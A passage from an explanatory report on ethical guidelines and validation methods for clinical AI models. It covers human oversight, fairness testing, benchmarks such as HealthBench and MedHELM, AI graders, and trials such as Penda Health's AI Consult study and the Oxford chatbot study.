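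The auditor would also need to know whether the duty is to inform patients or to get their consent, which a general principle of transparency does not specify. Singapore General Hospital, which does not seek explicit consent for its Note Buddy scribe, could meet a duty to inform with a clear notice but would fail a duty to get consent.

A duty to disclose still applies when the model changes, but the notice given to patients may no longer be accurate. If a clinic tells patients that no audio is stored, or names the company that processes it, the notice becomes false when the vendor starts storing audio or switches to another company. The clinic has to make sure that the vendor announces such changes, and someone at the clinic has to reread the notice each time.

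### Human oversight

Some versions of this demand require only that a person be responsible for the result, while stricter ones require a clinician to check every output before anyone acts on it. The doctors who correct Note Buddy's drafts appear to comply fully, but no one can tell from a finished note how carefully the doctor read the draft.

WHO warns of automation bias, the tendency of people who rely on a machine to overlook errors they would otherwise have spotted. A hospital could measure this by planting errors in draft notes during an exercise and counting how many the doctors catch. Software logs of reading times and edits are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a doctor who changed nothing may have received a draft with no errors.

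A more accurate model can let more errors into patients' records if doctors check its work less carefully. Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes, and doctors catch 80% of those errors. In 1,000 notes there are 50 errors, and 10 get into the records. An upgrade then cuts the error rate to 2%, but doctors now seldom see a mistake, so they read less carefully and catch only 40%. In 1,000 notes there are now 20 errors, and 12 get into the records.

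These numbers are invented, but the relationship is general. If *e* is the share of drafts with an error and *c* is the share of those errors that doctors catch, the share of finished notes with an error is *e* × (1 − *c*). In the example, doctors would have to keep catching at least half of the errors for the upgrade to do no harm. A hospital therefore needs to measure both *e* and *c*, and remeasure them after an upgrade. Vendors' published test results normally include only *e*.

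Careful checking also uses up the time the tool is meant to save. With Note Buddy, another 48 seconds of checking per consultation would cancel out the time saved.

WHO's 2026 report describes a case in which clinicians were nominally in charge and the tool still failed. A large US vendor of patient-record software built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using an older kind of AI that calculated risk and did not generate text. Independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. The company contested those findings but later released a new version. The many alerts tired clinicians out, which made the tool even less useful. Having a human in the loop is poor protection if there are too many false alarms for that person to take each one seriously.

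No clinician sees the answers when people ask ChatGPT about their health, so the AMA's demand that physicians review outputs can work for AI scribes and decision support but not for patient-facing chatbots. Protection for people using those chatbots has to come from testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

### Fairness across groups

*Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) cites a tool for detecting skin conditions. Fewer than 4% of its training images came from people with dark skin, and anyone who could see the data would have suspected a problem. Outsiders usually cannot see the training data of commercial foundation models, so they have to look for unfairness in the models' answers.

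Testers can check a model for bias by running a set of test cases and reporting the results separately by sex, age, ethnicity and language. They can also change only the patient's ethnicity or sex in a case where it should make no medical difference, and see whether the advice changes. They have to run each version of the case many times to tell bias from random variation.

The first method needs more data than most hospitals would expect. Suppose a tool gets 85% of 1,000 test cases right, and 40 of those cases are from one minority group. The margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about two percentage points for the whole set but about eleven for the minority group, so a serious gap in quality could easily go unnoticed. To get the group's margin down to three points, the hospital would need about 540 cases from that group, and as many from each other group it wanted to examine. Small hospitals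 could only do this by pooling their cases.

Even with good data, an auditor could not say whether the tool had passed, because WHO's principle of inclusiveness and equity does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. A hospital would have to choose a limit itself, preferably before seeing the results.

Fairness results apply only to the model version tested, so a hospital has to break down the results by group again after each upgrade. WHO warns that health systems in poorer countries may come to depend on models that developers update only for use in rich ones. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World*, a narrative review from February 2026, also finds that monitoring after launch is central to keeping patients safe.

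### How far researchers have taken up the principles

Most evidence on whether anyone follows these guidelines comes from counting papers. In the largest such review, Ihaddouchen and colleagues searched four databases and Google Scholar and found 673 papers, published up to December 2023, on AI in hospital care that discussed at least one of WHO's six principles. Two reviewers looked for keywords linked to each principle and judged whether a paper only mentioned the principle or treated it in depth, with extended reasoning, examples or a place in the study's methods. The table shows the share of papers that treated each principle in depth, for all 673 and for the 44 that developed a specific clinical tool.

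| WHO principle | All 673 papers | 44 papers developing a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |
| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% | 0% |

These figures overstate how much attention ethics gets in hospital AI research as a whole, because the sample excluded papers that ignored all six principles. The right-hand column is more worrying than the left. Only three of the 44 papers developing a tool discussed in depth who would be responsible for it. Responsibility is easier to settle before a product is on sale than after someone has been harmed, though some researchers may have thought the question premature because none of the 44 tools was in routine clinical use.

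The low score for responsiveness and sustainability matters most to whether the guidelines keep pace with new models. Ihaddouchen and colleagues discuss this principle mainly in terms of energy use and carbon emissions. BioDiritto's summary of WHO's guidance defines it more broadly to include continuous monitoring and adaptation to clinical needs. On that reading, researchers give the least discussion to the principle that deals most directly with change over time. Only one of the 60 papers on generative AI discussed it in depth.

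WHO's 2021 guidance seems to have made little difference to the depth of discussion. Papers covered an average of 2.0 principles in depth both before and after it. The number of papers grew from one in 2016 to 277 in 2023, but research on medical AI was growing anyway. Ihaddouchen and colleagues blame the limited depth on abstract guidelines such as WHO's, which address so many audiences that developers cannot easily turn them into design decisions. This criticism comes partly from inside WHO, since one member of the team, Andreas Reis, led the development of the organisation's 2024 guidance.

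The review cannot show what the 2024 guidance achieved, because its search ended a month before WHO released the guidance. The review was published in November 2025, 23 months after the search ended. Ihaddouchen and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a continuously updated review.

Two smaller reviews cover later work. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (2025) selected 27 studies from 316 records in four databases. Fourteen of the studies (51.8%) dealt with OpenAI's GPT models, and the most common concern was bias and fairness, in seven studies (25.9%). Ihaddouchen and colleagues found 49% for equity, but their review used a different sample and different counting rules, so the lower figure here does not show that interest in fairness has fallen. *Ethical and Practical Challenges of Generative AI in Healthcare and Proposed Solutions*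 (Tung, Hasnaeen and Zhao, 2025) analysed 54 articles published between January 2020 and May 2025, and found the proposed solutions fragmented and the existing frameworks poorly suited to AI that changes.

All three reviews examine what researchers write, so they don't show whether hospitals or research teams follow the six WHO principles. There is more direct evidence about governments. *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of the countries in WHO's European Region use AI for diagnosis, while one in twelve has a strategy for governing it. Many of these diagnostic tools are probably not generative. Still, the immediate problem in most of these countries is the lack of a strategy, rather than how often to revise one.

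### Which demands expire

The descriptions of the technology are the most outdated parts of these guidelines. In January 2024, WHO cautioned that nobody had yet proved that large multimodal models could accomplish a wide range of tasks. By 2026, it was clear that they could. Harrer argued in 2023 that larger models and more training data would amplify the risks, and expected the first commercial products within two years to be niche tools for managing health data. Since then, newer models have mostly scored higher on medical tests, and large health systems have adopted AI scribes. Harrer may still be right that a more fluent model's errors are more likely to mislead people.

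Most of the demands have held up better because they do not depend on those descriptions. Harrer's call for continual audits, for example, makes sense whether or not models are improving.

| Demand | Depends on what models can do? | What a new model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone answers for harm | No | Nothing |
| Patients know when AI is involved | No | Possibly the wording of the notice |
| Auditors check safety and performance regularly | No | The last audit's results no longer apply |
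| Patients in every group get good results | No | The hospital has to repeat its tests |
| AI assists clinicians and never replaces them | Yes | Which tasks the tool could do alone |
| A clinician checks every output | Yes | How many errors there are, and how many clinicians catch |
| Hospitals keep models out of unsuitable settings | Yes | Which settings are unsuitable |

Accountability is the clearest example of a requirement that still applies when models change. If a wrong note leads to a wrong prescription, the patient needs someone to answer for it, however good the model was. But the principle can be too vague to settle who is responsible. Suppose OpenAI retires a model, a scribe vendor moves to the successor without retesting, and the hospital is never told. Each of the three could blame the other two. WHO expects such disagreements and offers governments several ways to help injured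 patients. A court could presume that the model caused the harm unless the company shows otherwise. Under strict liability, a company would pay even if it had not been careless, although WHO notes that this could discourage the use of advanced models. A compensation fund could pay patients without proof of fault. Legislators can choose among these options without knowing which model comes next.

The value of checking every output depends on the model. Checking them all makes sense when errors are common and clinicians can recognise them. As errors become rarer, clinicians have to read more to find each one, and they probably become worse at finding them. If a model becomes more accurate than the person checking it, some of that person's corrections will replace right answers with wrong ones, so a rule that protected patients in 2024 could eventually harm them.

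That point does not seem to have arrived for treatment advice. The best model Zeng and colleagues tested still got some revised guidelines wrong, even when given the text. Drafting a routine letter may be different. The World Medical Association's 2025 statement allows for this difference by letting AI perform some tasks independently while keeping humans accountable for all of them. The AMA's emphasis on reviewing outputs is safer for now, but it is more likely to need revision.

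The uptake evidence suggests that guidelines should contain more than durable principles. Researchers have had WHO's principles since 2021 but mostly discuss them without putting them into practice. On transparency, for example, Ihaddouchen and colleagues contrast two teams. One designed a model for predicting deaths in intensive care to show how much each factor mattered over time, while the other only mentioned explainability as a challenge. A specific rule, such as requiring a doctor to approve each note, is easier to follow and audit, but someone has to notice when it has stopped being useful.

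A guideline could avoid some of this by tying the rule to a measurement. For example, it could require a clinician to check every note until the hospital has measured the current version's error rate, then allow checks on a sample once that rate is below a set limit. Any change of model would bring back full checking. Because such a rule isn't specific to one model, it can stay in force through many upgrades. The drawback is the cost of measuring, which a large hospital can bear more easily than a small clinic. The clinic would have to keep checking every note or rely on another hospital's figures, which may not hold for its own patients.

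In its 2026 report, WHO urges the World Medical Association and the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which write international standards for research ethics, to update their guidelines more often. It also suggests adding toolkits of checklists, templates and worked examples. A committee could replace a checklist in weeks, without waiting for the next assembly to revise the principles behind it. According to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*, WHO already recommends that health policy-makers who use AI keep their evidence current by combining automated searches with human checks. WHO could apply the same method to its own guidance on large multimodal models, starting by setting a date for the next revision.

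## How a clinical model is validated, from benchmarks to trials

Most ethical guidelines call for testing but leave the choice of tests to hospitals and developers. The available tests range roughly from questions written for the purpose, which take hours, to studies involving patients, which take a year or more. Tests that use exam questions or scored conversations are usually benchmarks. Clinical confirmation follows benchmarking and tests the model on real patient cases, in realistic encounters or in actual care.

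The times in the table are rough estimates for testing one new model version when the test itself already exists.

| Test | What goes in | Scoring | Time | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Multiple-choice questions | Share of answers that match the key | Hours | Whether the model can manage without options to choose from |
| Rubric-scored conversations | Written health conversations | Points for each criterion an answer meets | Hours to days | What people do with the answer |
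| Retrospective records | Notes and results of past patients | Comparison with what clinicians wrote or what happened later | Days, once the hospital has approved access | How the tool would have changed the care |
| Shadow deployment | Live cases, with the output hidden from staff | Comparison with staff decisions and later events | Weeks to months | Whether staff would follow good advice and reject bad advice |
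| Simulated patients | An actor or another model playing a patient | Checklist applied to the whole conversation | Days with software, weeks with actors | How common the simulated problems are in real life |
| Clinician adjudication | Outputs from any of the other tests | Clinicians' ratings, ideally without knowing the source | Weeks | Effects on patients |
| Prospective and randomised trials | Patients in actual care | Difference in errors or health between groups | One to two years | Whether the result holds for the next model |

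### Exam questions

The quickest test is to give a model multiple-choice questions and count the answers that match the answer key. In one question from the HeadQA set, the model must choose a drug for a six-year-old boy with diarrhoea and parasite eggs in his stool. A hospital can run thousands of such questions overnight. In a clinic, however, someone must first think to examine the stool, and the doctor must then choose a drug without a list of options.

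Exam benchmarks also become saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the questions can no longer rank them or reveal a decline. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) puts models' accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, at about 99%. At 99% on 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a model that scores 98.7% is indistinguishable from one that scores 99.2%.

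Contamination is harder to detect. It happens when a model's training text includes test questions, or close copies of them, so the model can recall an answer without working it out. Suppose a model can solve 80% of new questions, but 30% of the test was in its training text and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 86%, but the extra six points don't reflect any ability to handle a new patient's case.

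Benchmark designers can keep their questions secret, as Bedi and colleagues do with 14 of their 35 datasets, or keep collecting new ones. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), *LiveMedBench* adds new cases every week. Gumus's own benchmark has 65 questions based on 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of the major commercial models. Each data file also contains a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that anyone can later search for in a model's training data.

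Recent publication is only partial protection, because an earlier version of the review existed for 34 of the 65 questions and had reached the same conclusion in 18 of those cases. Gumus also had four openly available models search the medical literature. They averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1 when they could find the review, but between 0.32 and 0.57 on a subset of 40 questions where the review was hidden and only older papers were available. A doctor would want a tool to find the review, so the higher scores are legitimate, but they are weak evidence of how the tool would do on a question that nobody has reviewed.

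### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench replaces exam questions with 5,000 health conversations. The model under test writes the next reply, and a grader checks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. There are 48,562 criteria in all, and each carries positive or negative points. The grader is itself a model, GPT-4.1. It decides only whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score follows from a formula:

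score = (points for good criteria met − penalties) ÷ (all the positive points available)

Gumus uses the same formula in EvidenceAgentBench, with a fixed list of criteria, and counts a negative total as zero. Suppose a review found, with low certainty, that a drug may reduce hospital admissions, and a model answers that the drug "probably" reduces them. The model rates the evidence as moderate certainty because the trials were small, a reason the review also gives, and cites three papers, one of them on a different topic.

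| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction of effect | 3 | 3 |
| Correct size of effect, with its margin of error | 2 | 2 |
| Certainty within one level of the review's | 2 | 2 |
| Wording that matches the certainty ("may") | 1 | 0 |
| A reason the review gives for doubting the evidence | 1 | 1 |
| At least two relevant sources | 2 | 2 |
| Harms of the drug | 1 | 0 |
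| Penalty for citing an irrelevant source | | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

The answer scores 6 out of 12, or 50%. Without the irrelevant citation, it would have scored 83%. With an invented citation instead, it would have lost six points for the citation and scored 33%. The person who sets the points therefore decides how much a bad citation matters compared with, for example, leaving out the harms. In the real results, answers most often lost points for wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence, and 78% of those answers were worded too strongly.

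OpenAI also reports two subsets. HealthBench Hard contains the more difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria that several physicians agreed on. A newer benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advising on a patient's care, writing documents and looking up research. Physicians write the conversations, and at least three of them settle each set of criteria.

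OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives these scores, out of 100:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

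The scores are adjusted for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, even if the extra text doesn't help the reader. On HealthBench, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, so its raw score of 52.1 became 55.0.

Consensus is close to saturation. In an earlier comparison by OpenAI, six of seven models already scored between 88.7% and 92.8% on it. HealthBench Professional leaves more room for improvement, but some of its 21-point rise may be because OpenAI selected the cases partly for being difficult for its best models at the time. Those models failed some of the cases by chance, so their successors will tend to score higher even if they are no better overall.

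Comparing scores across reports is risky. OpenAI's older chart lists its o3 model, released in April 2025, at 59.8% on HealthBench, well above Sol's raw score of 52.1. The gap probably reflects differences in answer length or in how long each model could reason before answering, rather than a decline in OpenAI's health models over sixteen months. Published scores can also be wrong. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised that model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test.

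When OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional, it also had physicians do the tasks, with unlimited time and web access. The physicians scored 43.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-based product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This is good evidence that the product writes more complete answers than doctors do, but weaker evidence that its answers are more useful. A busy doctor may leave something out because it does not matter, and Bedi and colleagues note that criteria of the kind HealthBench uses reward exhaustive and risk-averse replies.

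A buyer who distrusts a developer's own benchmark can look for independent ones, but should check what they contain. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in October 2026 with 58 points. Only 35% of the index comes from health-specific tests, which measure medical knowledge and the avoidance of false answers. The rest comes from general tests of office work, tool use, long documents and reasoning. All these scores are for models, but Gumus notes that the FDA has proposed that makers benchmark the product as people will use it.

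### MedHELM and patient records

Bedi and colleagues at Stanford started by listing the tasks that clinicians do. After 29 clinicians commented, they revised the list to 121 tasks in five categories, from diagnosis to scheduling. They then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover the list. Seventeen already existed, and twelve of the new ones use electronic patient records, which contain abbreviations, gaps and contradictions that invented cases usually lack.

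When a task has a single right answer, such as a billing code, software compares the model's answer with it. For free text, three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) each rate the answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the mean of the nine ratings. Averaging can hide a serious fault. If all three models rate an answer 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, it scores (3 × 2 + 6 × 5) ÷ 9, or 4.0 out of 5. HealthBench's penalties suit medicine better, because a clear and complete answer can still be dangerous.

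In the comparison published in May 2025, DeepSeek R1 did best, matching or beating its rivals in 66% of head-to-head comparisons, followed by OpenAI's o3-mini with 64%. Across all nine models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 for communication with patients but only from 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, since a panel of models marking answers out of 5 probably gives higher scores than a test that requires an exact match with a billing code. All three grading models were also among the nine tested, and models are known to score their own answers more highly.

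Testing one model on all 35 benchmarks cost between about $800 and $1,800, so a large hospital could afford to repeat it for each release. Getting the data is harder. Hospitals have to protect patient records, which is one reason outsiders cannot run 14 of the benchmarks.

A test on old records can also penalise a model unfairly. In one of the datasets, some reference answers contained facts from parts of the patient's record that the models had not received. Removing the faulty cases did not change the ranking. A more basic problem is that a record shows what the clinician did, which may not have been right. It also leaves out anything the clinician did not ask about, so a model that would have asked a better question gets no credit for it.

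### When one model grades another

Physicians could not grade every answer to 5,000 conversations each time a model changed, so benchmarks like HealthBench depend on AI graders. To check its grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. The measure of agreement, macro-F1, averages how well the grader identifies criteria that an answer meets and how well it identifies those the answer fails to meet. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. As the grader, GPT-4.1 reached 0.709, which *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes as about the level of agreement between physicians.

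That comparison is less reassuring because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations, and on 25.8% of those about when to send someone to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and most of the rest was particular to the case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher when the medical question was uncertain. Benchmark designers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing fuller cases, though missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variation.

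For MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. Agreement was 0.47 between their panel of three AI graders and clinicians, and 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. The comparison used only 56 answers, and the confidence interval for the panel ran from 0.10 to 0.69. On consultation notes alone, the panel agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other (0.31 against 0.46). These results are too limited to conclude that AI graders can replace clinicians for checking notes.

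Average agreement can also hide a grader's consistent tendency to be more lenient or harsher than clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI graders passed more of a set of 50 answers than the stricter of two clinicians did. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared three commercial models as graders on five diagnostic and treatment tasks. Results varied by task, and no model matched physicians' agreement on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini both gave the answers an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave the same answers 59%. Measured agreement also depends on how the expert reference is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

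Some grading errors are easy to find if someone looks for them. Gumus sent the grader empty answers, which should meet no criteria, and found that it had applied the penalty for refusing to help on 14 of 30 questions. Gumus reworded the criterion because the grader had treated empty answers as refusals. The penalty for citing an irrelevant source was harder to fix. It accounted for most of the disagreement between two AI graders and changed the ranking of the models. In the worked example above, it deducted a third of the available points.

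Developers eventually retire the models used as graders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three MedHELM graders, has already been retired, and GPT-4.1 soon will be. Anyone who repeats these tests later will need a different grader, which will change the scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B to grade HealthBench. By macro-F1, Gemma agreed with physicians nearly as well as GPT-4.1 does (0.698), but it scored the same OpenAI model 6.4 points lower on Consensus. That difference is seven times the improvement from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, so no single correction would fix the difference. A hospital that changes graders also has to regrade the previous clinical model's answers, so it needs to have kept them.

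### Shadow deployment and simulated patients

In shadow deployment, a hospital runs the tool on live cases but hides its output from the people giving care. For example, a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency could read each arrival's notes for six weeks while nurses worked as usual. Reviewers would then check what happened to the patients on whom the model and the nurses disagreed. This tests the model on the hospital's own patients and their usual messy records, without its mistakes affecting their care.

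Dangerous errors are rare, so testing for them takes many cases. If a model makes no serious error in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). A hospital that finds no missed emergencies among 3,000 patients can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, and seeing that many patients takes about six weeks at 70 a day. The hospital also has to decide in advance whether anyone will read the hidden output in time to act on it, because the model may detect an emergency that the nurses have missed.

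In shadow deployment, clinicians do not see the model's output, so it cannot affect what they do next. At Penda Health in Nairobi, the AI tool comments while the clinician is still taking notes, which may prompt another question or examination. If it were tested in shadow deployment, the tool would receive only notes written without its help, and the test could not measure the benefits or harms of its comments.

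Tests with simulated patients let the conversation develop. An actor can play the patient, or another model can do so more cheaply. OpenAI uses models to play users in distress through long conversations, and measures the share of the tested model's messages that comply with its safety policy. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm conversations, but when OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in bad responses. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so they may exaggerate a problem that rarely occurs. But a live test can miss rare failures, which can be fatal in conversations about self-harm.

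Researchers can also test a model on patient cases written in advance. In one test, ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases physicians considered emergencies, according to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but sometimes missed early respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The figure depends on the mix of cases, so it does not mean that the chatbot misses half of real emergencies. Written cases also don't test how people use the chatbot, which matters because an Oxford study found that people consulting a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone.

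### Clinician adjudication

An AI grader is only a substitute for clinicians reading the answers. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with web access but no AI wrote answers to health questions, and a separate panel compared them with answers from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found that they missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI chose the questions and the qualities rated, and it sells the product, so a repeat by an independent group would be stronger evidence than another by the company.

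*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, recommends checking AI graders against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI graders. To follow this recommendation, a hospital could have clinicians rate a few hundred answers and use the AI grader only for criteria on which its ratings agree with theirs. The hospital would have to repeat this check whenever it changed the grader.

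### Trials in actual care

The best-documented large trials of generative AI in ordinary care come from Penda Health. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what a clinician enters in the patient's record and offers advice without being asked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that, across about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, this was a study of the quality of care, and fewer errors do not necessarily mean better outcomes for patients.

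A randomised trial then looked at patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without AI Consult. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because clinicians could carry what they learned from the tool into consultations without it. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

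Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. In absolute terms, the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics (in one, 329 patients were in the AI group and 24 in the other), and some clinics may see sicker patients.

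Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations did find better records in the AI group. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost four US cents per patient. An independent review attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths across the clinics to the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) led with the better decisions, which is accurate but could mislead a casual reader about patients' health.

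The effect may have been weak partly because clinicians often did not take the advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% and ignored it in 23%, and the experts considered the officers' decisions justified in 28% of cases. Benchmarks could not have predicted this because they test only the model's answers.

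Fourteen days may also be too short to show some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital defect and prescribed medication. Finding such a defect could matter a great deal to the child years later without affecting the rate of treatment failure within two weeks.

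The tool ran on GPT-4o, which Agweyu and colleagues identify as the May 2025 release. The first patients joined in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the stated release is wrong.

Northwestern Medicine's study of AI-drafted X-ray reports was also prospective, but it did not randomise patients or follow their health.

### What researchers have tested so far

Two reviews found that few studies reach the later stages of validation. The first, published in *JAMA* by a team that also included Bedi, examined 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare from 2022 to 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care, according to OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing exams, and 19.5% tested diagnosis.

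*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40.3% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37.0% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 22.7% |
| Of these, prospective randomised trials | 19 | 0.4% |

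The rise from 5% to 22.7% suggests that researchers are using real data more often, but the two reviews selected and classified studies differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A study can also use real data without testing a tool in care. For every randomised trial, there were about 54 other studies with patient data and 90 based on exams. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30.

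Models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how well trained the humans were. Exam studies alone therefore give a hospital a poor idea of what to expect on its wards.

### Speed against relevance

Gumus ran 940 tests of four models on a single laptop in four days. The Kenyan trial took 14 months from its first patient to publication, and in that time OpenAI released at least five numbered models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Only tests like Gumus's can be repeated for every release, but they provide the least evidence about what happens to patients.

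More money would speed up trials only to a point. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospitalisations. At their enrolment rate, recruiting that many would take about 29 months, which is as long as GPT-4o's commercial life and about twice that of a typical Claude model. A network ten times as large could enrol them in three months, but it would still have to follow them up, analyse the data and get through peer review. Those steps took over eleven months for the Kenyan trial.

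Agweyu and colleagues accept this and call their result "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". Some of their findings probably apply to later models. The clinicians' reluctance to act on alerts has more to do with habits, workload and software design than with GPT-4o, and it would persist with a more accurate model. The error rate of the advice, however, applies only to the version tested.

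The clinic network could get more out of each trial by keeping the records given to AI Consult and running each new model on them. Clinicians would then compare the new advice with the old, without knowing which was which. This would take weeks and would show whether the new advice is at least as good as the advice in the trial. The network would still have to measure in its clinics whether clinicians follow the new advice more often.

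## Why published studies describe older models, and what reporting checklists can do

By the time a journal publishes a clinical study of a language model, the model's developer has usually released a newer one. Critics objected that the models in a University of Oxford study of chatbot health advice were out of date, and the study's paper gives nearly all the dates needed to see how that happened.

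### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

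The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. In each answer, they chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

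Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

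The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and only seven of those participants added more later. Participants also struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% correct.

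The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

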